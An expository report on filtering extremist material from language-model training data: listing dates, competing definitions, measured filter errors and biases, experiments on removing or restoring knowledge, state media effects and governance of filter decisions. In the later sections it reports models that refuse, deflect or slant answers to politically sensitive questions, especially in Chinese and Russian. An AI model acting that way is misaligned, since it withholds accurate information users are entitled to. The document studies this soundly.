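The filter removes all 40,000, although other people wrote 39,000 of them. The State Department revokes the listing 37 days later. The developer releases the model on 1 December and withdraws it at the end of 2026, so for 13 months people use a model whose training data was filtered under a listing that had already been revoked. When they ask how Syria's president came to power, a model that can't search the web has to answer with little knowledge of the reporting that names his group.

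If the developer had run the same filter on 9 July, it would have kept all 40,000 documents, including the claims of suicide bombings, even though the texts had not changed since June. A filter based on praise of violence would have removed the bombing claims and kept the statements about running Damascus on either date.

Some groups stay on terrorist lists for years after the reasons for listing them have gone. In 2016, Colombia's president asked the United States to remove the FARC, a guerrilla army, once it had signed a peace deal, but it stayed on the list until December 2021, as Lee and Tominaga recount. In the meantime, former guerrillas formed a legal political party, which took seats in Colombia's Congress and kept the initials FARC until early 2021. A filter that removed training data containing the names of listed groups would therefore have removed the party's election programmes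 too.

New listings also affect text published before them. Palestine Action published material for five years before Britain banned it, when people could still legally praise the group. A developer that applied the British list in August 2025 would have removed text from those years too. If the Supreme Court now quashes the ban, a developer that kept a copy of the documents can restore them to the training data for its next model.

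## What gets removed when the definition changes

To keep its filter from depending on the date of a listing, a developer can instead have a language model apply a written definition to each document. What the filter removes then depends on the definition's wording and on how the model applies it. Nikolaev and Mattheis measured both effects on real training data. Evidence is less direct on how much peaceful or minority writing such filters remove by mistake, and the best of it comes from older obscenity filters and from social networks.

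### Three definitions, the same 200,000 documents

Nikolaev and Mattheis tested definitions of extremism by the British government, Berger and Schmid. The British definition centres on attacks on rights and democracy, and Berger's on hostility towards an out-group. Schmid describes extremism in a democracy as political expression that the moderate mainstream doesn't accept. He adds a long list of typical traits, such as fanaticism, intolerance and a willingness to use any means, including violence.

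Four freely downloadable models judged every document in the Dolma sample against each of the three definitions separately, then against all three at once, answering yes if the document met any of them. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rechecked the flagged documents against the combined definitions. The table gives the number of documents each model flagged, with the number that passed the recheck in brackets.

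| Model | British definition | Berger | Schmid | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 195 (150) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 390 (217) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 (195) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 526 (241) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 (221) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 986 (274) |
| Llama 3.3 | 587 (225) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 1,262 (280) |

Google's Gemma 4 flagged the fewest documents, and GPT-4o mini agreed with it most often. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents under the British definition and 301 under Berger's. Of the 343 documents flagged under either definition, 153 (45 per cent) were flagged under both. A developer that switched from the British definition to Berger's would stop removing 42 documents and start removing 148 others. The British and Schmid definitions overlapped more, with 154 of 246 documents (63 per cent) flagged under both.

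Dolma has about 25,000 times as many documents as the sample. If the sample's rates hold across the whole collection, switching from the British definition to Berger's would change the filtering outcome for nearly five million documents.

Some of the disagreement comes from Gemma 4's mistakes rather than the definitions. The recheck removed documents that GPT-4o mini classified as meeting none of the three definitions. Among the confirmed documents, the British definition and Berger's shared 128 of 198 (65 per cent), while the British definition and Schmid's shared 135 of 172 (78 per cent). Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that the British definition and Schmid's are almost equivalent in practice. That slightly overstates the similarity, since the outcome for more than a fifth of those 172 documents still depended on which of the two definitions Gemma 4 used.

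Changing the model made at least as much difference as changing the definition. Under the British definition, Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged three times as many documents as Gemma 4. Which definition was broadest also depended on the model. Berger's flagged the most documents with Gemma 4 and the fewest with Qwen 2.5, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama 3.3 also flagged more texts under Berger's definition alone than when it could use any of the three, which can't happen if a model applies the definitions consistently.

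All four models are modest by the standards of late 2026, and better ones might agree more closely. But even if a developer adopted a government's definition word for word, the government couldn't predict what the filter would remove without knowing which model applied it.

### Thirty texts and one human reader

Mattheis read thirty of the texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition.

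| What she found | British definition | Berger | Schmid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist narrative | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech only | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Presents extreme ideas as normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two models had each classified all thirty texts as extremist, but she found extremist narratives in only ten. Nine were right-wing, and two of those openly called for violence. The tenth was left-wing, the story of a Filipino factory worker who joins the New People's Army, a communist guerrilla force.

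The results reflect each definition's priorities. Berger's definition, which focuses on hostility between groups, picked out four texts that were only hate speech, while the British definition, which requires a threat to rights or democracy, picked out none. But with just ten texts for each definition, a difference of five extremist texts to two could easily be due to chance.

One of the four news reports covers the murder of two Algerian diplomats by al-Qaida in Iraq. A blocklist of the names on the UN's al-Qaida list would have removed that report and probably kept all ten extremist texts, most of which come from bloggers and commenters. The definition makes a different error on the same thirty documents, removing news along with the extremist texts.

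The four texts that Mattheis couldn't judge concern Sri Lanka, Pakistan, Nigeria and Malaysia. The Pakistani text briefly reports a speech in which a party leader warned that critics of her party's founder would have their tongues ripped out. The Nigerian one reports a statement by a group that claimed to have tried to kill a state governor. Readers in Lahore or Abuja would probably recognise both as news. The Malaysian text is a column warning an opposition party that it is pushing the country towards civil war, and readers need some knowledge of Malaysian politics to tell whether the warning is a threat or an expression of fear. Mattheis could leave these texts undecided, but a filter has to keep or remove each one, and the models had already marked all four for removal.

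One text that she classed as hate speech came from Uncyclopedia, a parody of Wikipedia. The text makes a deliberately absurd argument that Jesus wasn't Jewish and includes many antisemitic jokes. Her classification is defensible, but a court in a country that protects satire might disagree.

Another of the extremist or hateful texts came from a site where investigative journalists publish leaked chats from extremist groups. It is a real example of the same problem as the historian's copy of the Harbour Front's communiqué. The models had to ignore the source, so they treated the journalists' copy like the original.

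None of the thirty texts contained jihadist narratives. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that technology companies, which face legal pressure to remove jihadist material, may do so before crawlers can copy it, or that Dolma's sources contain little of it. The sample is too small to support either explanation. If one in ten of Dolma's extremist texts were jihadist, a random sample of ten would still include none about 35 per cent of the time.

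### How they reached one in 2,000

The estimate that one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful combines the recheck with Mattheis's reading. GPT-4o mini confirmed roughly 200 documents in a sample of 200,000, though the number depended on the model and definition. Mattheis read thirty documents and found extremist narratives or hate speech in 16, or about half. Half of the 200 confirmed documents is 100, or one in 2,000 of the sample. Counting only the extremist texts, a third of those she read, gives about one in 3,000.

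Nikolaev and Mattheis regard their figure as a minimum because they couldn't recheck the documents that the models hadn't flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that Dolma's developers had already filtered the collection with a classifier for toxic language, so the extremist texts in the sample are ones that the classifier missed. The rate in an unfiltered crawl could be higher.

Halving the count relies on one person's reading of thirty texts. Another sample of thirty could plausibly have given an extremist or hateful share anywhere from about 36 to 70 per cent, and a second reader might have classified some of the same texts differently.

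The three definitions in the study are similar, which is a more important limit for the choice between national definitions. One comes from a British government, another from an American researcher and the third from a European scholar who wrote it for democratic societies. Nikolaev and Mattheis tested no definition from Indian, Russian or Chinese law. A page campaigning for a peaceful referendum on Khalistan probably wouldn't count as extremist under any of the three definitions but could still break Indian law. If definitions this similar disagree about a third or more of the documents that Gemma 4 flagged, definitions that differ over whether peaceful separatism is extremist should disagree about many more.

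The sample is also all in English, so it contains little of what Uyghur, Kurdish or Punjabi activists write for their own communities. Repeating the experiment with India's statute or China's 29 types of risk would be fairly easy, because the instructions to the models are public and only the definition would need to change. Finding readers who know the politics of each place well enough to check the results would be harder.

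### Whose writing a crude filter removes

Researchers have studied filters for obscene and toxic language for longer than filters for extremism. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages that Google had used to train its T5 model. Google's researchers had deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally drawn up to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

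Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31 per cent were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The list deleted 42 per cent of pages that a language program classified as African American English and 32 per cent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent of those classified as White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged many web pages. But such errors alone can't easily explain a gap of nearly seven to one, and the list included words that some communities use among themselves without hostility.

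The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the deleted pages and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these dealt with the law on same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using this kind of blocklist.

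Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the same list and six other filters on web pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 release. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each and matched the people named in them to a database that recorded their gender and origin. Then they counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
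|---|---|---|---|---|
| The C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| A list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| The toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| A quality filter modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

"Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West, such as African Americans. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Pornography explains part of this difference, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The filters did not consistently disadvantage people by origin. The benchmark counts the people a text mentions, not who wrote it, so it can't be used to confirm or refute Dodge and colleagues' findings about dialects.

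"Harmful" is as unstable a category as "extremist". Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and another program flagged 2,155, but they agreed on only about a quarter of the combined total. That is less agreement than Gemma 4 showed between any two definitions of extremism. The most frequent matches for the list of hateful terms included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A filter that used this list would remove sentences from histories of slavery and from wedding announcements.

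The quality filter removed far more text than any filter aimed at harm, but it kept 69 per cent of the sentences that those filters had flagged as harmful. It is more likely to keep pages that resemble those Reddit users like to share, and a leaflet from a small exile movement may not resemble them. A developer could therefore lose much of a movement's writing before applying any definition of extremism, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

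### Prison conditions, martyrs and war crimes

Evidence about dissidents is better for social networks, where the people affected can complain and investigators can look into individual cases. Meta's Oversight Board has dealt with two cases that depended on terrorist lists.

The Oversight Board decision *Öcalan's isolation* (2021) concerns Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the PKK, whom Turkey has imprisoned on an island since 1999. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted his picture and urged people to discuss his solitary confinement. The post didn't mention the PKK, endorse violence or ask for his release. An automated system flagged it, a moderator removed it as support for a terrorist, and a second moderator agreed.

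Facebook, now Meta, had put Öcalan on its own list because the United States had listed the PKK as a terrorist organization. American law protected the post, but the company treated its discussion of his prison conditions as support. The speech rule Facebook based on the American listing was therefore much stricter than American speech law.

Facebook had written an exception for such posts in 2017, partly because of concern about how Turkey was treating Öcalan. It lost the exception a year later while moving to a new review system, and nobody noticed for three years. Facebook found the mistake only because the user appealed to the Board. It restored the post but told the Board it couldn't determine how many others it had wrongly removed.

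The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) examines Meta's treatment of an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Extremists use it to glorify killers, but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents, as civilians in war or while serving their country, and some families name their children Shaheed. Meta removed every post that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous people and organisations, without its usual exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta based the list partly on American government lists, and it was at least as long as they were.

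Meta believed this word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also accepted that it was removing a good deal of speech that praised nobody, particularly from Arabic speakers. It had begun to reconsider the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree internally on a replacement. NDTV reported that a study Meta commissioned found its moderation had harmed the human rights of Palestinians and other Arabic speakers.

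The Oversight Board recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use or carry one, or a reference to a listed attack. According to the Board, Meta agreed in July 2024 to end the blanket ban.

This is a rare case in which a company narrowed a definition and someone measured the effect. The Board's analysts found that the number of posts a day that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent, according to *expanding free expression*, a page on Meta's response. The figure covers only popular posts, and some of the rise may reflect events in the Middle East rather than the new rule. It also doesn't show how many of the additional posts glorified violence. CyberWell warned in *Meta’s Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* that the ban had been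 a safeguard and that Meta was already leaving prohibited material online. A policy can remove too much and too little at once, since a ban on one word doesn't cover praise that uses other words.

Programs that look for violent images can also remove records of war, as happened with videos from Syria. In 2017 YouTube began to rely more on machine learning to find extremist videos, and it soon took down footage and whole channels belonging to Syrian activists, local journalists and groups that monitored air strikes. It restored some of them after protests. By 2020 about a fifth of the 1.75 million YouTube videos catalogued by the documentation project Syrian Archive were no longer online. Owners had probably deleted some of these themselves, so YouTube's filters account for only part of the loss.

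These videos showed bombed hospitals and executions, as terrorist propaganda often does, and a program that recognised only the images couldn't tell who was filming or why. Prosecutors and human rights investigators also look for propaganda videos in which armed groups record their own crimes, so removing a correctly classified video can still destroy evidence.

### From posts to training data

Removing a document from training data does less harm to its author than taking down a post. The web page stays online, the author keeps their account, and a prosecutor can still download videos. Nikolaev and Mattheis go further and argue that freedom of expression is probably not the main concern with training data, because training a model on a text is different from letting someone post it. Their argument is reasonable when applied to writers' interests, but not to readers' interests.

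Moderators' error rates don't apply to training filters either. Moderators often judge a picture and a few words within seconds, during a war, while a training filter can read a whole article and the filtering can take months. A careful filter could make far fewer mistakes than Meta did with "shaheed".

A rule about a listed group can still spread to other people's writing when training data is filtered, because that spread doesn't depend on speed. A government lists the PKK, a company adds the group's founder, Abdullah Öcalan, and a program learns to treat his name as a sign of terrorism. In February 2025 Öcalan called on the PKK to lay down its arms and dissolve. A filter that searched for his name would remove that appeal and any writing about it that names him.

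A developer that trains a filter's classifier on posts that moderators removed also trains it to repeat their mistakes. In the Öcalan case, the Oversight Board told Facebook to take wrongly removed posts out of its own classifiers' training data where necessary. Meta also trains AI models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Any post it deletes before collecting the data never reaches the model, so its moderation can act as an unannounced training data filter.

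Facebook couldn't count its wrongful removals, but a developer that keeps a copy of what its filter removes can estimate its own. It can draw 1,000 of the removed documents at random and have people with the right languages read them. If 200 turned out to be news reports, the developer could estimate that news made up 20 per cent of what it had removed, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Outsiders could do the same for C4 because they could rebuild the collection without the word list and see which pages the list had removed. None of the largest developers has published such a count for extremist text.

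## What removing extremist text does to a model

The choice between a British and an Indian definition matters to users only if removing a text from the training data changes how the model behaves. A developer could count the news reports its filter removed by mistake and still not know whether losing them changed the model's answers. Experiments show that filtering can stop a model from learning a technical subject, but there is much less evidence about filtering political ideas.

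### Removing biology and medicine

To test their filter for bioweapons knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others only on text that passed the filter. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology that didn't list possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

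The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. One of those later safeguards soon failed even when the model was trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

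In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version of the training data, they deleted whole documents about medicine. In another, they used a classifier to label every token and replaced only the medical ones with a blank marker.

Researchers who filtered medical text out of training data measured the damage by asking how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It would need about 1/7,000 of the power used to train the largest model with blanked tokens, and about 1/30 of the power used to train the largest model with deleted documents. Both methods worked better on larger models. The model with blanked tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly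 worse in biology, but not in other subjects.

Blanking tokens would work well for the newspaper report in the Harbour Front example, because a filter could remove the two sentences quoted from the communiqué and keep the journalist's account. But Rathi and Radford also found that even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. Labels for extremism are likely to be worse than labels for medicine, since even models given the same definition disagree about which documents fit it.

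### Why ideology is harder to remove

Filtering for toxic or generally harmful text has had weaker results. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on such filtered data, and found that they weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that medical words are unfamiliar to a model trained without medical text, whereas insults are mostly made of words that also appear in the rest of the training data.

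Political ideology falls somewhere between a technical subject and a tendency. The details of a laboratory method may appear in only a few papers, but the Harbour Front's demand for independence appears in news reports, histories and its opponents' speeches. A model trained without the communiqué could still infer the case for independence, partly from texts about other separatist movements. It would be more likely to lack the Front's slogans, exact wording and the details of its internal disputes.

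If this is right, filtering would reduce a model's knowledge of obscure ideologies more than its knowledge of well-documented ones. Deleting neo-Nazi websites would leave thousands of history books that explain Nazism. Deleting the website of Corvia's peaceful referendum campaign might remove nearly everything written about it, especially if few foreigners had written about the campaign. No experiment has tested this, but the reasoning suggests that a broad definition could do the most damage to small, peaceful movements, which there is least reason to filter.

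An early experiment filtered training data by political opinion. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues wrote short statements of racist and jingoistic views. They added each statement after the opening of every document and had a language model calculate how likely the statement was to follow. A high probability suggested that the document expressed a similar view. Using this method after a word blocklist, they removed 3.7 per cent of the data, and small models trained on the rest produced less toxic text.

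That result shows that filtering by viewpoint can affect tone. The researchers measured toxicity with a tool that detects rude or disrespectful comments, so the result doesn't show whether the models became less likely to argue politely for racist policies. The filter was also imprecise. When people read a sample of the documents marked for removal, they classed 9 per cent as harmful, 6 per cent as explaining or opposing harmful views, and 83 per cent as harmless. Ngo and colleagues warned that someone could use the same method to remove opposition speech by writing different statements.

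### Slang that models misread

Removing extremist text may also make a model worse at recognising it. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. They tested seven chat models on the slang of both groups, and specialists in the groups' rhetoric judged the answers.

One Incels post described a film about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER". "Roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder, as Elliot Rodger, an incel icon, did. Llama 3.3 interpreted "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as extreme emotional distress. A moderator who relied on that translation would have missed both references to death.

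Llama 3.3 correctly defined 45 per cent of the Incels terms when given little besides the term itself. When given ten posts that used the term, it correctly defined 90 per cent of the Incels terms and 74 per cent of the Stormfront terms. Stormfront's users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context. A police analyst with a folder of posts could therefore get useful help from a model that knew little of the slang, but an analyst with only one unfamiliar message might not.

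The researchers suggest that developers contribute to these mistakes by removing toxic text, but they didn't compare filtered and unfiltered models. They did find that further training a smaller classifier on posts from the two forums raised its score for rating how radical a text was by up to 5 points out of 100. Training on one extremist ideology sometimes helped with another. The researchers propose separate models for generating text and for monitoring extremism, so a developer could filter extremist material from the generating model's training data and keep it for the monitoring model.

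### Toxic text and later correction

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained models with about a billion weights on the same 20 billion tokens of fairly clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which they treated as almost entirely toxic. As the share of 4chan text rose from zero to 25 per cent, the models became better at detecting toxic language but also produced more of it.

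The researchers then tried several ways to correct the models. "Steering" in the table means adjusting a model's internal signals while it writes, to push it away from toxic language. The scores measure the toxicity of the model's replies to one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10 per cent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
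| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was worse at first but better after each method was applied. Strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text, but weak steering did little harm. Once 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, the benefit from steering began to shrink.

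Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model represents a concept more distinctly when its training data contains more examples of that concept. In a tiny test model, they measured how closely the internal direction for one pattern lined up with the direction for any other. A rare pattern overlapped heavily with the others, and the overlap fell as they added examples of it. If toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts in this way, suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts.

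These results are a poor guide to the effect of filtering an ordinary web crawl. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that a 10 per cent share is roughly 200 times the natural rate of extremist and hateful text. The smallest amount of 4chan text that Li, Chen and colleagues added was 5 per cent. Their experiment shows that adding toxic text can help later correction, but removing the little that is already in a crawl might make no measurable difference.

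Rathi and Radford found that removing a subject from the training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about that subject later, depending on how it is removed. They taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents deleted refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers who filter extremist text may face the same problem, because most filters delete whole documents.

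Even the models with blanked tokens had trouble telling one missing subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer that removed all text about Khalistan might similarly struggle to teach the model to refuse requests to praise Babbar Khalsa while still answering questions about the peaceful referendum campaign.

### Labelling, hiding and rewriting

A developer can also keep a text and label it. Li, Chen and colleagues compared their approach with two labelling methods from earlier research. One adds a toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." Once trained, the model receives the label for harmless text before it writes. On the test prompts in the table, the two methods reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On a second set, designed to provoke toxic replies, they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.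 Both methods slightly weakened the model's general ability to predict text.

Labelling extremist text, unlike deleting it, lets a developer apply several national definitions at once, because one document can carry several labels. A developer could mark the Harbour Front's communiqué as banned in Brell and legal in Arden, then supply the right label for each user. The studies of toxicity labels did not test anything like this. Anyone who downloaded the model could choose the most permissive label, so this method would have the same weakness as output rules.

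Rathi and Radford also tested leaving the medical tokens in the text as context without training the model to predict them. This removed less medical ability than blanking the tokens, and the resulting model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. A historian might prefer this method to blanking, since the model would still have the context needed to interpret the surrounding text.

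Rewriting has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce two false versions of a set of biology papers, one with subtle errors and one with obvious ones, and mixed them into the training data. They expected this to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover, but further training on the rewritten papers often improved the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject in general. Rewriting a manifesto to remove its calls for violence is a different task, but a developer that did it would be attributing its own words to a political group.

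### Chinese models and political questions

If a state's definition of extremism shapes a model, the effect should show in the model's answers. Several studies comparing models from different countries have found national patterns in how they handle political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models in several languages about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. The American models Claude and GPT also varied by language, refusing more often in Chinese.

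*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examined four Chinese models and found that when they didn't comply in English, they usually refused openly. In Chinese they were more likely to deflect the question or give limited help, which they did in 23 per cent of political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. A test that counted only open refusals would have made the models look less restricted in Chinese than they were.

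In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered politically sensitive questions factually in English refused or slanted their answers in Chinese. This doesn't show that anyone filtered the pretraining data. A model that can explain in English what happened at Tiananmen Square must have learned about it somewhere, so its refusal to do so in Chinese looks more like the result of post-training than of missing text.

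The developer might still have filtered only its Chinese text and kept foreign accounts in English, as a company following China's training data standard could do. Some refusals in the 2025 comparison were also statements that the model had no information about the politician, which a thorough filter would produce. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by questioning a finished model. They would need the training data or a second model trained without the filter.

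### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. They further pretrained copies of Llama 2, a model with 13 billion weights and little Chinese in its training data, each on one of three sets of Chinese text: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. Every version then received the same kind of post-training in English, so differences between them should come from the added text.

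After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 random web pages answered that it was, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

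This is good evidence that pretraining text can change a model's political answers even when post-training stays the same. But the effect may differ in size for commercial models. The articles were concentrated at the end of Llama 2's training, whereas they would be scattered among trillions of tokens in a commercial model's training data. Adding state news is also different from removing dissidents' writing, although both give the state's view a larger share of the training data.

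Waight and colleagues found signs of the same influence in American models. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China without knowing the language of the prompts. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language if the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These comparisons can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, or the effects of state media from those of other differences between languages.

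State-coordinated news probably enters training data through the open web. In a public collection of Chinese web text, 1.6 per cent of documents shared long passages with such news, and the share rose to 24 per cent among documents containing some political keywords. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of those sites would miss most of them.

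*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured state media in FineWeb, a widely used family of web collections. State outlets supplied 0.19 per cent of its English pages in 2025, but 17.8 per cent of its Uyghur pages. More than half of those Uyghur state-media pages came from outlets under government control, a category that includes the American government's foreign broadcasters as well as outlets in authoritarian countries.

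A filter can increase state outlets' share of the Uyghur pages by removing pages from other sources. If a developer removed a fifth of those other pages as separatist, state outlets would supply 21.3 per cent of what was left. The same thing can happen before a developer filters anything. In mid-2024, government-controlled outlets supplied about 60 per cent of the English state-media pages. A year later they supplied 93 per cent, probably because many independent outlets had blocked web crawlers.

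National law can shape a model even if its developer filters nothing, because people may never publish what their government bans. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian text for this reason. They argued that Russia's restrictions on LGBT expression had suppressed other opinions, so an unfiltered crawl would teach the model the state's view. They also cited a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Correcting for Russian censorship in this way required the developers to decide which Russian opinions were propaganda.

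### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained matched models under two countries' definitions of extremism. Such an experiment would need at least three models with the same design and post-training. One could be trained on data filtered under German law, another on data filtered under Indian law, and a third on data with the same amount of text removed at random. Researchers could then compare how the models explain the case for Khalistan, how well they recognise extremist slogans, and how they respond to training in what to refuse.

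A small version would be affordable, since Li, Chen and colleagues trained each of their models in less than 12 hours on 16 specialised chips. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more powerful as models grew, so a small model might understate the effect. A web crawl may contain too little Khalistan material for a small model to learn much from it. Researchers would also have to turn each country's statute into instructions for a filter and find readers who could tell whether the filter had applied the statute correctly.

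## Who decides, and who can appeal

Nobody has measured how much the choice of definition changes a model, so whoever chooses cannot fully know the effect. It is therefore important that outsiders can discover mistakes and get the developer to fix them. A developer's own staff now decide what to filter. A government, an industry body, an independent board, a court or a panel of citizens could decide instead, and each has done some similar work, mostly on social media or on rules for chatbots.

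### The list Facebook kept secret

Meta, known as Facebook until late 2021, is the best-documented case of company staff making such decisions for the whole world. In 2012 it banned organisations with a record of terrorism or violent crime, and the ban grew into a long list of "dangerous" people and organisations. Facebook deleted posts that praised anyone at the top level of the list, but users couldn't see who was on it.

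In January 2021 the Oversight Board asked Facebook to publish the list, or at least some examples, after a case about a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels. The Board's record of its recommendations shows that the company declined after a "feasibility assessment". The Board repeated the request that July in its decision on Abdullah Öcalan. Facebook answered that publishing the list would endanger its employees and help banned groups evade the rules.

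That October The Intercept's *Revealed* published a leaked copy of Facebook's list, with more than 4,000 entries. Nearly 1,000 gave the American sanctions list as their source, and many included passport or phone numbers that also appear on it. The leaked list also named charities, hospitals, more than 200 musical acts, an Iranian tractor manufacturer and a dead 14-year-old Kashmiri child soldier. One entry had a note that a senior Google employee had raised it, although Facebook said it didn't work with other technology companies on its lists.

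The leak let outsiders check what Facebook had said about the list. The company defended the list by citing its duties under American law. Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* replied that hundreds of the entries did not appear on any American government list, and that American law doesn't require platforms to delete praise even for groups that do. The leaked copy still included several Houthi groups and affiliates months after the Biden administration had removed the Yemeni movement from the State Department's terrorist list.

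Facebook's list included more than 250 white supremacist groups, while those of the UN, the EU and five national governments included only thirteen between them. A company's staff can therefore correct a bias in government lists. But until somebody leaked Facebook's list, nobody outside the company could credit it for this or object to its listing of a tractor manufacturer.

In its 2024 opinion on the word "shaheed", the Oversight Board asked for much less: how many entries each level of the list contained, and how many Meta had added or removed in the past year. According to SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights group, Meta answered that people might misinterpret the figures without seeing the list, which it still refused to publish.

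### What an independent board can order

Meta could refuse because it set up the Board so that rulings on individual posts bind the company but policy recommendations don't. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* promises only a public reply within 60 days. Just Security adds that the Board can't hear a case if restoring the post could expose the company to criminal liability or retaliation by a government. That rule excludes many of the disputes in which a state's definition of extremism matters most.

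A similar board for training data would be even weaker, because restoring one document to several trillion tokens will rarely change a model, whereas restoring a post matters a great deal to the person who wrote it. Nearly all the important decisions about a filter are policy decisions, such as how to word the definition or whether to exempt news. A developer that wanted its board to have real influence would have to make the board's policy decisions binding.

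The UN has a better design than Meta, which can reject its Board's advice by doing nothing. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. It strengthened the role in 2011. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or the Security Council itself decides to.

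### The industry's shared database

GIFCT, the technology industry's counterterrorism forum, runs its database of digital fingerprints as a shared warning system. As GIFCT explained in 2021, a member company that removes a terrorist image or video can upload its fingerprint and label it. Every other member decides what to do with a match under its own rules, and can tell the rest if it disagrees with the label or thinks the file is less serious.

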